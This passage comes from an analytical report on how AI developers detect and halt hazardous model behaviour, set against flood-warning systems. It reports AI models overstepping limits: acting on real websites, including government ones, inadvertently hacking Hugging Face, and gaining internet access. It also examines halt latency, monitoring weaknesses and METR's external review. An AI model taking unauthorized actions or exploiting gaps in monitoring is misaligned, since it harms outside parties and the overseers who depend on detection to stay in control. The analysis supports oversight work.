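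Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions its models had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It described the effects as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protected everyone outside the company from a repeat without requiring the websites' owners to do anything.

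In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access.

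This arrangement avoids several of the delays in the flood cases. The company that detects the problem also owns the switch, so no regional committee has to meet, and nobody has to explain the danger to a stranger at four in the morning. The 11-day pause shows that OpenAI's managers were willing to stop valuable work at least once. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. The full delay is

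T = detection + decision + halt

If monitoring takes an hour to notice a problem and managers take ten minutes to decide, the halt accounts for less than 1% of the total time. A model that takes one action every five seconds would complete 840 actions before the order to halt and seven more before it stopped. OpenAI's halt would not have helped Anthropic with the Philadelphia tip in July, because nobody knew there was anything to halt.

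Monitoring is also the hardest part for outsiders to judge. In October METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also came to think, from some examples left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than published evidence suggested.

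METR was reviewing Anthropic, so its doubts do not apply directly to OpenAI, but they do show that a company's published account can make its monitoring look better than it is. A weather service with a poor flood model loses credibility when a river floods without a warning, but if a company's monitoring misses something inside its own network, there may be nobody else to notice. Giving reviewers such as METR regular access to the alarms, including those that staff dismissed, would provide some of the missing outside check.

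### Gaps in the record

Most of these warnings concern computer security, which probably makes the four-element model look better suited to AI than it is. Security teams already have a way to distribute fixes, and often know what to do once they learn of a flaw. None of the warnings concerned an AI-designed disease or a model that had copied itself beyond its developer's control, and none required households to do much beyond accepting updates.

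Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to disclose about the encryption weaknesses, in consultation with the government, and they benefit from appearing responsible and from showing how capable their models are. The NCSC's confirmation that the discovery is valid supports the central claim, but not the companies' account of how promptly they reported it. The record omits hazards that a company noticed but kept to itself, and those that nobody noticed.

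Even less is known about what recipients did. Nobody has published figures on whether organisations installed updates faster after the June, August or November warnings. A rise in attacks does not mean that people ignored the warnings, since there might have been more breaches without them. The encryption warning will be easier to evaluate because anyone can test a public server. If Loizou and Ghadafi repeated their June scan early in 2027 and again six months later, they could see whether British organisations had begun to switch. To credit the warning, they would also have to show that adoption had grown faster than before, including among organisations whose providers had not made the change for them.
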